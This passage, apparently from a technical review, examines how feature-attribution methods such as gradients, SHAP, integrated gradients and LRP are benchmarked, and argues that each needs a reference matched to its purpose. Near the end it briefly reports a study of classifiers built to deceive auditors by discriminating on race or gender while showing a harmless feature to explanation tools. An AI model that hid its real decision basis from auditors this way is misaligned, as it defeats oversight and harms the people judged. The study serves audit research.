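$$\frac{2 \cdot (-1) + (-1) \cdot (-3)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.14$$

| Exact method | Reference: gradient | Reference: coefficient × value | Reference: Shapley values |
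|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 | 1 | 0.80 |
| SHAP | 0.14 | 0.80 | 1 |

None of these methods makes an error, yet each ranks first under one reference, and the gradient and SHAP each rank last under the other's reference. Averaging the three columns would not show which method is best. Gradient × input would have the highest average, 0.84, compared with 0.65 for SHAP and 0.62 for the gradient, but only because its scores lie between those of the other two.

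Cosine similarity separates all three methods here. Of the simpler metrics, rank correlation does not separate SHAP from coefficient × value, and sign agreement does not separate the gradient from coefficient × value.

### A climate benchmark with one reference

The same pattern appears in neural networks with hundreds of inputs. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values are anomalies, or differences from the seasonal average. The quantity to predict is a sum of one curve per grid point:

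$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i), \qquad C_i(0) = 0$$

Each curve consists of straight pieces with different slopes. With a baseline of zero, grid point $i$ contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$, which is the reference. The network trained on these data explains slightly more than 99% of the variance in new samples.

On 100,000 test maps, the gradient and SmoothGrad have an average correlation of about 0 with the reference, while gradient × input and integrated gradients reach about 0.8. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in output, also reaches about 0.8. The basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons in each layer, does too.

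Even a perfect gradient would get a correlation near zero, because about half of the anomalies are negative, and multiplying a slope by a negative anomaly reverses its sign. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore conclude that gradients may suit questions about sensitivity but do not measure contributions. They could also have tested whether gradients suit questions about sensitivity, because they chose the slopes and so had a matching reference for the gradient.

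For a sum of separate curves, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero return $C_i(x_i)$ exactly. If the network had learned $F$ perfectly, they would have scored 1, apart from a small numerical error. They scored 0.8, so the shortfall must come almost entirely from the network's imperfect learning of $F$. Neighbouring grid points have similar temperatures, so the network can probably shift weight between them and still predict well.

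This is clearer with a linear regression on the same data. Gradient × input decomposes a linear model exactly, but here it scores only about 0.55 because the regression explains just 65% of the variance. This is another case of the blame problem, and the error comes entirely from the model.

### Methods grouped by what they compute

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Niklas Koenen and Marvin Wright sort methods for neural networks into four groups:

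| Group | Examples | What a score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Slope at the input |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient × input, LRP | Contribution relative to a baseline built into the method, often zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a baseline the user chooses |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Contribution relative to the average over a background distribution |

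The Shapley-based methods in the table average DeepLIFT or integrated gradients over many baselines.

Koenen and Wright trained networks on data from additive formulas and tested the methods in two ways. In one, they correlated each feature's scores with its true effects across 1,000 inputs. This makes a single reference fair to three of the four groups, because changing the baseline in an additive model shifts all of a feature's contributions by the same amount, which doesn't affect the correlation.

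The Shapley-based methods and the reference-based methods with a mean baseline did well throughout. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but worse on curved ones. The gradient's correlations were around zero for continuous features and often negative for binary ones.

The other test used 20 features, of which only ten affected the outcome. For each input, Koenen and Wright checked whether the ten features with the largest absolute scores were those ten. The gradient was now almost perfect for linear effects and categorical features. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a mean baseline, which had nearly matched the Shapley-based methods before, showed clear weaknesses because features close to their means get scores near zero and drop out of the top ten. The Shapley-based methods were the most reliable overall and beat the gradient on nonlinear effects when there was plenty of training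 data.

The gradient therefore went from last place to near the top when the question changed from how much a feature contributes to whether the model uses it.

### Three references for the Lorenz-63 equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give each kind of method its own reference. Their test case is the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection from 1963 that became the standard example of chaos. Its state consists of three numbers, which change over time as follows:

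$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z$$

They trained a small neural network, called an emulator, to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state. A conventional solver takes 25 steps to compute that state. The emulator explains 99.99% of the variance in the test data.

The references come from the equations, not from the network. Each solver step has a 3 × 3 table of derivatives, which shows how a small change in each variable before the step affects each variable after it. By the chain rule, multiplying the 25 tables gives the derivative $J_{oi}$ of forecast variable $o$ with respect to starting variable $i$. Meteorologists call this calculation the tangent-linear model. Higgs and colleagues use it in three formulas, where $s$ is the starting state and $s'$ a baseline state:

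| Reference | Formula | Methods it is meant to match |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | $J_{oi}(s)$ | Gradient |
| State-weighted derivative | $s_i \, J_{oi}(s)$ | Gradient × input and three variants of LRP |
| Path-integrated derivative | $(s_i - s'_i) \int_0^1 J_{oi}\bigl(s' + \alpha (s - s')\bigr)\, d\alpha$ | Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values |

They compare all seven methods with all three references at 500 states. With three inputs and three outputs, this gives 4,500 scores per method. They use four metrics:

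- **Sign agreement** is the share of scores with the correct sign, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference scores.
- **Dominant-variable accuracy** is how often a method finds the input with the largest effect. Guessing would be right a third of the time.
- **Mean rank correlation** compares the order of the three inputs for each output. With only three inputs and no ties, each comparison can only give 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.
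- **Magnitude correlation** is the correlation between absolute scores, pooled over all states.

Each family of methods scores highest against its own reference. For the two families that measure contributions, the ranges are:

| Metric | Own reference | The other family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99 (without one LRP variant) | 0.19–0.33 |

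Higgs and colleagues describe the mismatched sign agreement as reasonably good, but random signs would score 0.5. The magnitude correlation shows the effect of a mismatch more clearly. A method that scores at least 0.86 against its matching reference would appear to fail in a benchmark that used only the other reference.

The seven methods and three references also fall into three clusters when Higgs and colleagues correlate all their scores with each other, and each cluster contains one reference and the methods it was built to match. Signed scores in the gradient cluster have a correlation of −0.08 to 0.02 with those in the gradient × input cluster, but ignoring signs raises the correlation to as much as 0.35. A benchmark that compares only absolute scores therefore makes the two kinds of method look more alike than they are.

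The near-zero correlation is partly due to a symmetry of the Lorenz equations, which stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so every state has a mirror image. For the inputs $x$ and $y$, which account for two-thirds of the scores, exactly one of the derivative and the state-weighted derivative changes sign between a state and its mirror image. Any agreement at one state therefore cancels out at the other, and even exact scores would have a low correlation.

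### Errors of the emulator and errors of the method

The matched scores depend on the emulator's accuracy as well as the quality of the methods. Software computes a network's gradient exactly, so any gap between the gradient and the derivative reference comes from emulator error. For the other methods, the gap combines emulator error and method error.

Higgs and colleagues use this to study what the network has learned. They find that its explanations agree least with the physics in the stable outer loops of the system, where its forecasts are best. They suggest that small errors do not grow there, so a network can predict well even with the wrong derivatives. If so, forecast accuracy is poor evidence that a network has learned the physics.

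The metric may explain part of this result. It is based on the cosine, which depends on the size of an error relative to the derivatives, and the derivatives are larger in the unstable region. An error of 0.1 at right angles to a derivative vector of length 1 lowers the cosine by 0.005. If the vector has length 5, the same error lowers it by 0.0002.

A test of the methods themselves would use the network's own derivatives in the three formulas. Higgs and colleagues avoid this because it would make the network part of the standard for judging its explanations. The test would be pointless for the gradient, which would be compared with itself, but LRP and sampled Shapley values could still fail it.

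Another problem with the path-integrated reference is that it follows the formula for integrated gradients and matches Shapley values only approximately. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) examines common statistical models for which the two methods give the same scores and others for which they differ. The Lorenz equations multiply only different variables, as in $xy$ and $xz$, and the two methods agree on such products, so they would give the same scores over a single very short time step. Over several steps, the products combine into terms such as $x^2 z$. If $x = z = 1$ and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients assign ⅔ of this term to $x$ and ⅓ to $z$, while the Shapley values are ½ each.

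A lower score for exact Shapley values than for integrated gradients would therefore not be evidence of an error. A better reference is the exact Shapley values of the physical system. Computing them takes only eight runs of the solver, one for each combination of actual and baseline values of the three variables.

The state-weighted derivative is the least convincing of the three references. Higgs and colleagues present it as a new construction rather than an established physical quantity, and its components don't generally add up to the right total. For the product $ab$ at $(2, 3)$, it is $(6, 6)$, so gradient × input would match it perfectly despite counting the product twice.

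*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* takes its reference from the model under test, which avoids emulator error. It uses artificial images, tables and time series from which researchers can remove one component cleanly, and the reference is the resulting change in output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without component } j)$$

But this reference also favours one kind of method. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, the reference values for $ab$ are also $(6, 6)$. Occlusion matches them exactly, while the Shapley values of $(3, 3)$ would be too small by this standard.

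### The baseline has to match too

Even two methods from the same group can seem to disagree if they use different baselines. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show this with a network that estimates the global average temperature from a simulated temperature map. For one map of the year 2022, the network returns 15.4°C. They explain this output relative to four baselines:

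| Baseline map | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | 15.4°C |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C |
| Year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the baseline is 1850–1880, but not when it is zero. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP give almost identical maps when they share a baseline, probably because the network is close to linear. Comparing one method's zero-baseline map with the other's 1850–1880 map would show a large disagreement caused by the baselines rather than the methods.

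The choice of baseline can even bring a method's results close to those of another group. When Higgs and colleagues ran SHAP with a background of real states close to the one being explained, the pattern of importance across the system resembled that of the gradient. Benchmark designers should therefore choose the reference according to a method's settings, not its name, as OpenXAI's results for integrated gradients also suggest.

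Benchmarks without a reference explanation have the same problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when a test deletes the highest-scoring features, the ranking of methods depends heavily on what replaces them.

### Does matching make comparison impossible?

One objection to matched references is that a benchmark can no longer identify the best method overall. If a gradient method scored 0.95 and a SHAP estimator scored 0.90, readers couldn't tell from the scores which one to use, because the scores measure success at different tasks.

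This is a loss for anyone who wants a single leaderboard. But a leaderboard with one reference doesn't show which method is best overall either. In the linear example, the winner depends entirely on which reference the designers choose.

A more serious danger is matching references to methods too closely. If every method had a reference built from its own formula, no method could fail, and the state-weighted derivative comes close to being such a reference. A benchmark should have one reference for each question, not one for each method. If a method is meant to divide an output among the features, relative to a baseline of zero, its reference should add up to the right total. The double counting in gradient × input would then show up as an error.

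Matched references can still expose bad methods within a group. The α1β0 variant of LRP passes on only the positive contributions at each layer. In the Lorenz test, its scores correlate at 0.68 with gradient × input, compared with 0.95 for the other two variants. In one map from the 2021 climate benchmark, it gave the whole Atlantic Ocean a positive score, although the ocean's true contribution was negative.

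Some comparisons between groups are still possible. Gradients and Shapley values can both help identify the features a model uses, so Koenen and Wright's test with ten relevant features is fair to both. Mismatched scores are also useful if the benchmark labels them as a measure of how well one method can substitute for another.

### What a benchmark should report

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using feature attributions should report. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Most of the items apply equally to benchmarks, and several would have explained results that otherwise look like failures of a method:

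| Item | What to report | Why it matters for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and exact output explained | Explaining the opposite class reverses every sign |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and whether scores keep their signs | A category split into several columns can change the ranking |
| R3 | Baseline or background distribution | Zero and the mean give different contributions |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ |
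| R5 | Path or sampling design | Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide some interactions differently |
| R6 | Axioms that the method satisfies | Shows whether the scores should add up to a total |
| R7 | Number of samples, random seeds and approximation error | Too few samples can make a sound method look inaccurate |
| R8 | Whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised | Scores that stay the same do not explain the model |
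| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | These also need to match the method |
| R10 | Known weaknesses in the setting | Correlated features, for example, affect many methods |

R1 is the easiest item to get right. For instance, Xie and Al-Moubayed require all methods they compare on one classifier to explain the same output, and they do not compare the sizes of scores between classifiers.

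R9 can bring the original problem back. One of the measures that Sarpong and Commey accept is infidelity, the XAI-Bench metric that treats scores as slopes. They use it in their own example of a good report, on SHAP scores for a credit-risk model. But they also note that a smoothed gradient achieves the best possible infidelity. For a linear model with weights $w$ and random feature changes of standard deviation $\sigma$, the infidelity of scores $\phi$ is

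$$\sigma^2 \sum_i (\phi_i - w_i)^2$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the exact gradient of $2a - b$ has an infidelity of 0. The exact Shapley values $(-1, -3)$ have an infidelity of 0.13, which is worse than the 0.05 from scoring every feature zero.

The checklist is for studies that use attributions, so it has no item for the reference explanation. A benchmark should also state which quantity its reference contains, which baseline and value function the reference uses, and whether it describes the model, the data or a physical system. The benchmark should run exact gradients, exact Shapley values and random scores through the same metrics, at least on models small enough. If exact Shapley values score 0.14, as they do against the gradient in the linear example, readers can see that a similar score for a SHAP estimator does not necessarily indicate an error.

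When two methods still disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend a series of checks before drawing any conclusion:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks reveal no difference that could explain it.

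## Does the purpose of an explanation decide which ground truth is right?

The purpose of an explanation determines whether the reference should contain slopes or contributions, but for some purposes neither is enough. Tests without a reference explanation involve the same choice, because their settings also favour one or the other.

### What contributions reveal about small changes

People often use SHAP scores to predict how a model would respond if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these predictions can be no better than guessing. The theorems cover every method that is complete and "linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature gets the score it would get if its term were the whole model.

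Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees the attribution scores for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds to small changes in one feature. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. The user can apply any decision rule to the scores, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often the rule is right under each hypothesis, in the worst case over all models. A coin flip is right half of the time under each, so its two rates add up to 1. The main theorem is that with a complete and linear method, the two rates never add up to more than 1, whatever rule the user applies.

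The theorem assumes that the background includes values of the feature outside the range of small changes. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside this range with straight pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks are rich enough, but linear models aren't.

An example with a single feature illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose incomes are spread evenly on a scale from −1 to 1, and the applicant is at 0. The model's output is 0 at that point and rises with slope 1 between −0.2 and 0.2. It is flat to the left of this range and falls with slope −6.25 to the right. The average output is then −1, so completeness requires a score of 0 − (−1) = 1 for income.

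A second model reverses only the middle piece, so that the output falls with slope −1 between −0.2 and 0.2. To stay connected, the left piece moves up by 0.4 and the right piece moves down by 0.4, so the average output is still −1 and the score is still 1. A small raise would help the applicant in the first model and hurt them in the second, but the scores are identical. Changing the slope of the right-hand piece could give either model any other score. The general proof likewise keeps the local behaviour fixed and changes the model elsewhere until the average output produces the desired score.

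The gradient does distinguish the two models, since it is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues state more generally that the gradient always shows whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. However, in their proof, how small is sufficient depends on the model. For any fixed range, a rich class also contains models that are flat at the input but not slightly further away, and their gradient at the input is zero, as it is for models that are flat throughout. The claim holds if there is a limit on how fast slopes can change. SHAP can fail even then, for example when a feature is at its mean.

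Failures can be common. For the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases. They state one condition, that $x^n$ averages between ½ and 1 over the background, but their proof also requires the background mean to be zero. If it is not zero, the rate can be much lower. For example, the rate is about 1% with $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.87.

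### Experiments with trained networks

Attribution scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded the network's response. They then checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the response and whether it was unusually strong.

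SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

SHAP's failure may be due in part to the rule used to predict direction. The rule predicts that raising a feature will raise the output if the feature's score is above some threshold, which treats a contribution as a slope. In a linear model, this gives the wrong direction for features below their mean, but dividing the score by the feature's value minus its mean would recover the slope exactly. The theorem rules out such a correction in the worst case, but not for nearly linear networks.

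The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation. They were generally better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the mean. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline the score always has the same sign as the average slope.

### What the theorems do not show

SHAP still decomposes the output correctly in the income example, where income has a score of 1 in both models because the applicant's output is 1 above the average. Conversely, two models can be identical near the applicant, and so have the same gradient there, while income has a SHAP score of 1 in one and −1 in the other. Someone who used the gradient to decide whether income raised the applicant's output relative to the average could therefore do no better than guessing either.

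The warning applies to how people use Shapley values in practice. One study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, interpreted values close to zero as evidence that eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference is still unsafe, since positive and negative contributions can cancel.

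Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and a user wants to detect a change of $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. According to their formula, $n$ random evaluations detect it with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give 92%. With ten features that can change together, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, so the approach is cheap for one feature but expensive for combinations.

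### When is a local explanation informative?

Gradients have a similar weakness when the class of possible models is rich enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who knows the type of model and its output for one input. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

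By this definition, gradients are uninformative for differentiable models in general, even if the models' steepness is limited. Reshaping a model in a tiny neighbourhood of the input can change its slope there without changing its outputs on the sample. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.

SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but they become informative if the depth is limited. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep tree can fit any sample using tiny regions that avoid all such inputs.

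The result also holds for sums of one-feature trees, which SHAP decomposes exactly. SHAP's scores can therefore account perfectly for one applicant's output but support no definite conclusion about anyone else's. No finite number of additional explanations changes this.

Günther and colleagues suggest supplying extra information about the model's complexity. Suppose a bank reports that each thousand euros of debt lowers an applicant's score by 0.3 points, and that this slope changes by at most 0.01 points per thousand euros for each thousand-euro change in debt. The applicant then knows that paying off five thousand euros would raise the score by 1.5 points, give or take 0.125 points.

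The definition is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain, even though a trained model is unlikely to be the worst one that fits an explanation. It also ignores some real information. Because SHAP is complete, subtracting the sum of the scores from the output gives the model's average output over the background, but the definition doesn't count this because no finite sample of outputs can contradict an average. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary, though not sufficient, for a good explanation. That requirement is too strong for a bank that only wants to explain one applicant's score, because its explanation makes no claim about other inputs.

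### Matching references to purposes

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. Someone deciding where to invest the next dollar needs the gradient, which favours the second investment by almost ten to one. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. These contributions explain where the final capital came from.

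Loan applicants and auditors ask a wider range of questions:

| Purpose | Suitable reference | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of a small, feasible change | Gradient, scaled to the size of the change | The slope may change along the way |
| Predict the effect of a large change | The model's output for the changed input | Needs a separate evaluation for each change |
| Explain why a score differs from the average | Interventional Shapley values with a matching background | Other ways of dividing interactions are possible |
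| Find features that the model ignores | Changes in output as each feature varies, at many inputs | Cannot prove that a feature is never used |

Neither gradients nor Shapley values reliably predict the effect of a large change to the input. The saturating network from earlier, $\min(x, 1)$, outputs 1 at $x = 2$. Reducing $x$ to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5, but the gradient predicts no change, and the Shapley value relative to a baseline of zero is 1. Evaluating the model at 0.5 gives the correct answer. If several features change at once, Shapley values with the new input as the baseline can divide the total change among them.

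When an explanation is meant to account for a difference from the average, its purpose also helps to decide which background to use. A rejected applicant may want a comparison with accepted applicants, while a bank monitoring its portfolio may want one with all applicants.

When the goal is to find features that a model ignores, a nonzero gradient or interventional Shapley value proves that the model uses the feature. A zero at one input does not prove that the model ignores it, because features the model uses can also score zero.

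Some purposes require more than a description of how the model responds to separate features. If an applicant takes a better-paid job, their savings and rent may change too, so predicting their new score requires knowing these real-world effects. Someone who wants to know which features guarantee a decision needs a logical analysis of the model, and even exact Shapley values can mislead them about this.

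### Can removal tests settle the dispute?

A benchmark could try to avoid choosing a reference by removing features and checking whether the output changes as the attribution scores predict. Ancona and colleagues propose a test of this kind called Sensitivity-$n$. Despite its name, it tests contributions, not sensitivity. A method passes if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ set to zero})$$

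When $n$ is the total number of features, this is completeness with a baseline of zero. For $n = 1$, each score must equal the change from removing that feature alone, which is how occlusion defines its scores. For the product $ab$ at $(2, 3)$, removing either feature or both lowers the output by 6. Scores of $(6, 6)$ therefore pass only for $n = 1$, and scores of $(3, 3)$ pass only for $n = 2$. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study pass for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

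They therefore measure the correlation between the two sides of the equation instead, using 100 random sets of features for each $n$ and about a thousand inputs per dataset. Which method does best depends on how many features the tester removes. Occlusion does best for small sets, but its correlation falls as $n$ grows, and integrated gradients better capture the joint effect of many features. In one test on handwritten digits, removing pixels in the order occlusion ranks them has more effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients has more effect.

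It also depends on what replaces them. For the model $2a - b$ at $a = 0.5$, $b = 3$, three replacements give three different winners:

| Replacement | Output minus output after replacing $a$ | Output minus output after replacing $b$ | Scores that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | −3 | Coefficient × value |
| Background mean, $(1, 0)$ | −1 | −3 | Shapley values |
| Current value minus 1 | 2 | −1 | Gradient |

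The match is exact for each feature alone and for both together. A removal test therefore has a built-in reference, which the tester sets by choosing the replacement.

Unfamiliar inputs are another problem. *AttributionLab* examines this with a hand-built image network of 17 layers that counts pixels of certain colours, so the pixels that matter are known. The study ranks attribution methods by how well their positive scores match the pixels that count in favour of the predicted colour. It then compares this ranking with the rankings from three removal tests. Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, and deletion removes them in that order. In a second version of the network, colours outside the dataset cause erratic outputs, as unfamiliar inputs often do in trained networks. The table shows the rank correlations with the designed ground truth:

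| Removal test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts erratically to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-$n$ | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the network reacts erratically, removal tests become less reliable and the insertion ranking is almost unrelated to the designed one. But the correlations are well below 1 even without this effect, perhaps partly because the designed ground truth treats all the pixels that matter as equally important, whereas removal tests measure how much they matter.

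The designed ground truth also favors some baselines over others. Integrated gradients fail the study's accuracy threshold with a black baseline but pass when the baseline is the images' true background color, a very dark grey. With a black baseline, background pixels differ slightly from the baseline and can receive credit, which the benchmark counts as an error.

### Predicting the output from the top features

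Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject both fixed references and removal tests. Like Rahnama and colleagues, they object to using the same coefficients as the reference for every input. They also show that OpenXAI's agreement metrics give an explanation the same grade whether a model's weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. The fault lies in metrics that use only ranks and signs, since cosine distance would distinguish the two models. They argue against removal tests on the grounds that a model's outputs for artificial inputs should not affect how explanations for real inputs are evaluated.

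Their alternative, AXE, grades an explanation by how well its most important features predict the model's output:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores for an input.
2. Find the $k$ data points most similar to the input in those features alone.
3. Predict the model's class for the input from its classes for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for all inputs and report the share of correct predictions.

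*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests AXE on models built to deceive auditors. These models decide by race or gender on real data, but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. A good metric should give higher scores to explanations that rank the protected feature first. AXE did so in all ten cases. Of OpenXAI's two perturbation metrics, one failed in three cases and the other in seven, because the deception also affects the artificial inputs they use.

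However, AXE is not neutral between gradients and Shapley values. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if $2a - b$ is positive, where $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal features. With enough data, neighbours that share the input's value of $a$ mostly get a "yes" if $2a$ is positive, and neighbours that share its value of $b$ mostly get a "yes" if $-b$ is positive. The Shapley values of $2a - b$ are $2a$ and $-b$, and the one with the larger absolute value always decides the sign of the sum. Shapley values therefore get a perfect AXE score with $n = 1$, while the gradient always ranks $a$ first and scores about 85%.

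A feature can also predict the output without the model using it. Suppose a model adds ten independent features with equal weights, and the dataset also has an unused column containing their total. An explanation that always picks the unused column would score 100% on AXE, while one that always picks the same used feature would score about 60%. AXE detected the deceptive models in these tests, but it cannot in general distinguish features the model uses from unused ones that predict its output well.

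### Do benchmark scores predict usefulness?

If an explanation is meant to help people make decisions, researchers can measure directly whether it does. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, collecting 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from two datasets on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, short written reasons and the case data. They then judged whether the case was a risk and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. In a control condition, participants saw no explanation.

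The table shows results for five of the eight versions. An odds ratio above 1 means better accuracy or higher confidence than without an explanation, or higher clarity than average:

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
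| Background filtered by model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The zero baseline did best on a deletion test but had the lowest clarity, perhaps because a comparison with a person of age zero and no income means little to a reviewer. The version with a filtered background did best on an insertion test and concentrated its scores on the fewest features, but participants also tended to find it confusing. Across individual cases, no benchmark measure was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and confidence was lower when explanations concentrated on fewer features.

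Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores cannot replace studies with people, and warn that explanations may encourage over-reliance on the model. Their evidence supports the conclusion about benchmarks well for the measures they tested. The warning needs more evidence, because higher confidence with unchanged accuracy does not show that people followed the model's mistakes more often. The joint-marginal version could also have a modest benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for its effect on accuracy runs from an odds ratio of about 0.8 to 1.7, and a ratio of 1.7 would raise a reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 80%.

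Decision accuracy is also a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. Participants in every condition saw the model's risk score, so even a perfect account of how the model reached it might not have improved their decisions. The study also cannot show whether slopes or contributions are the better ground truth, because all eight versions were Shapley values.
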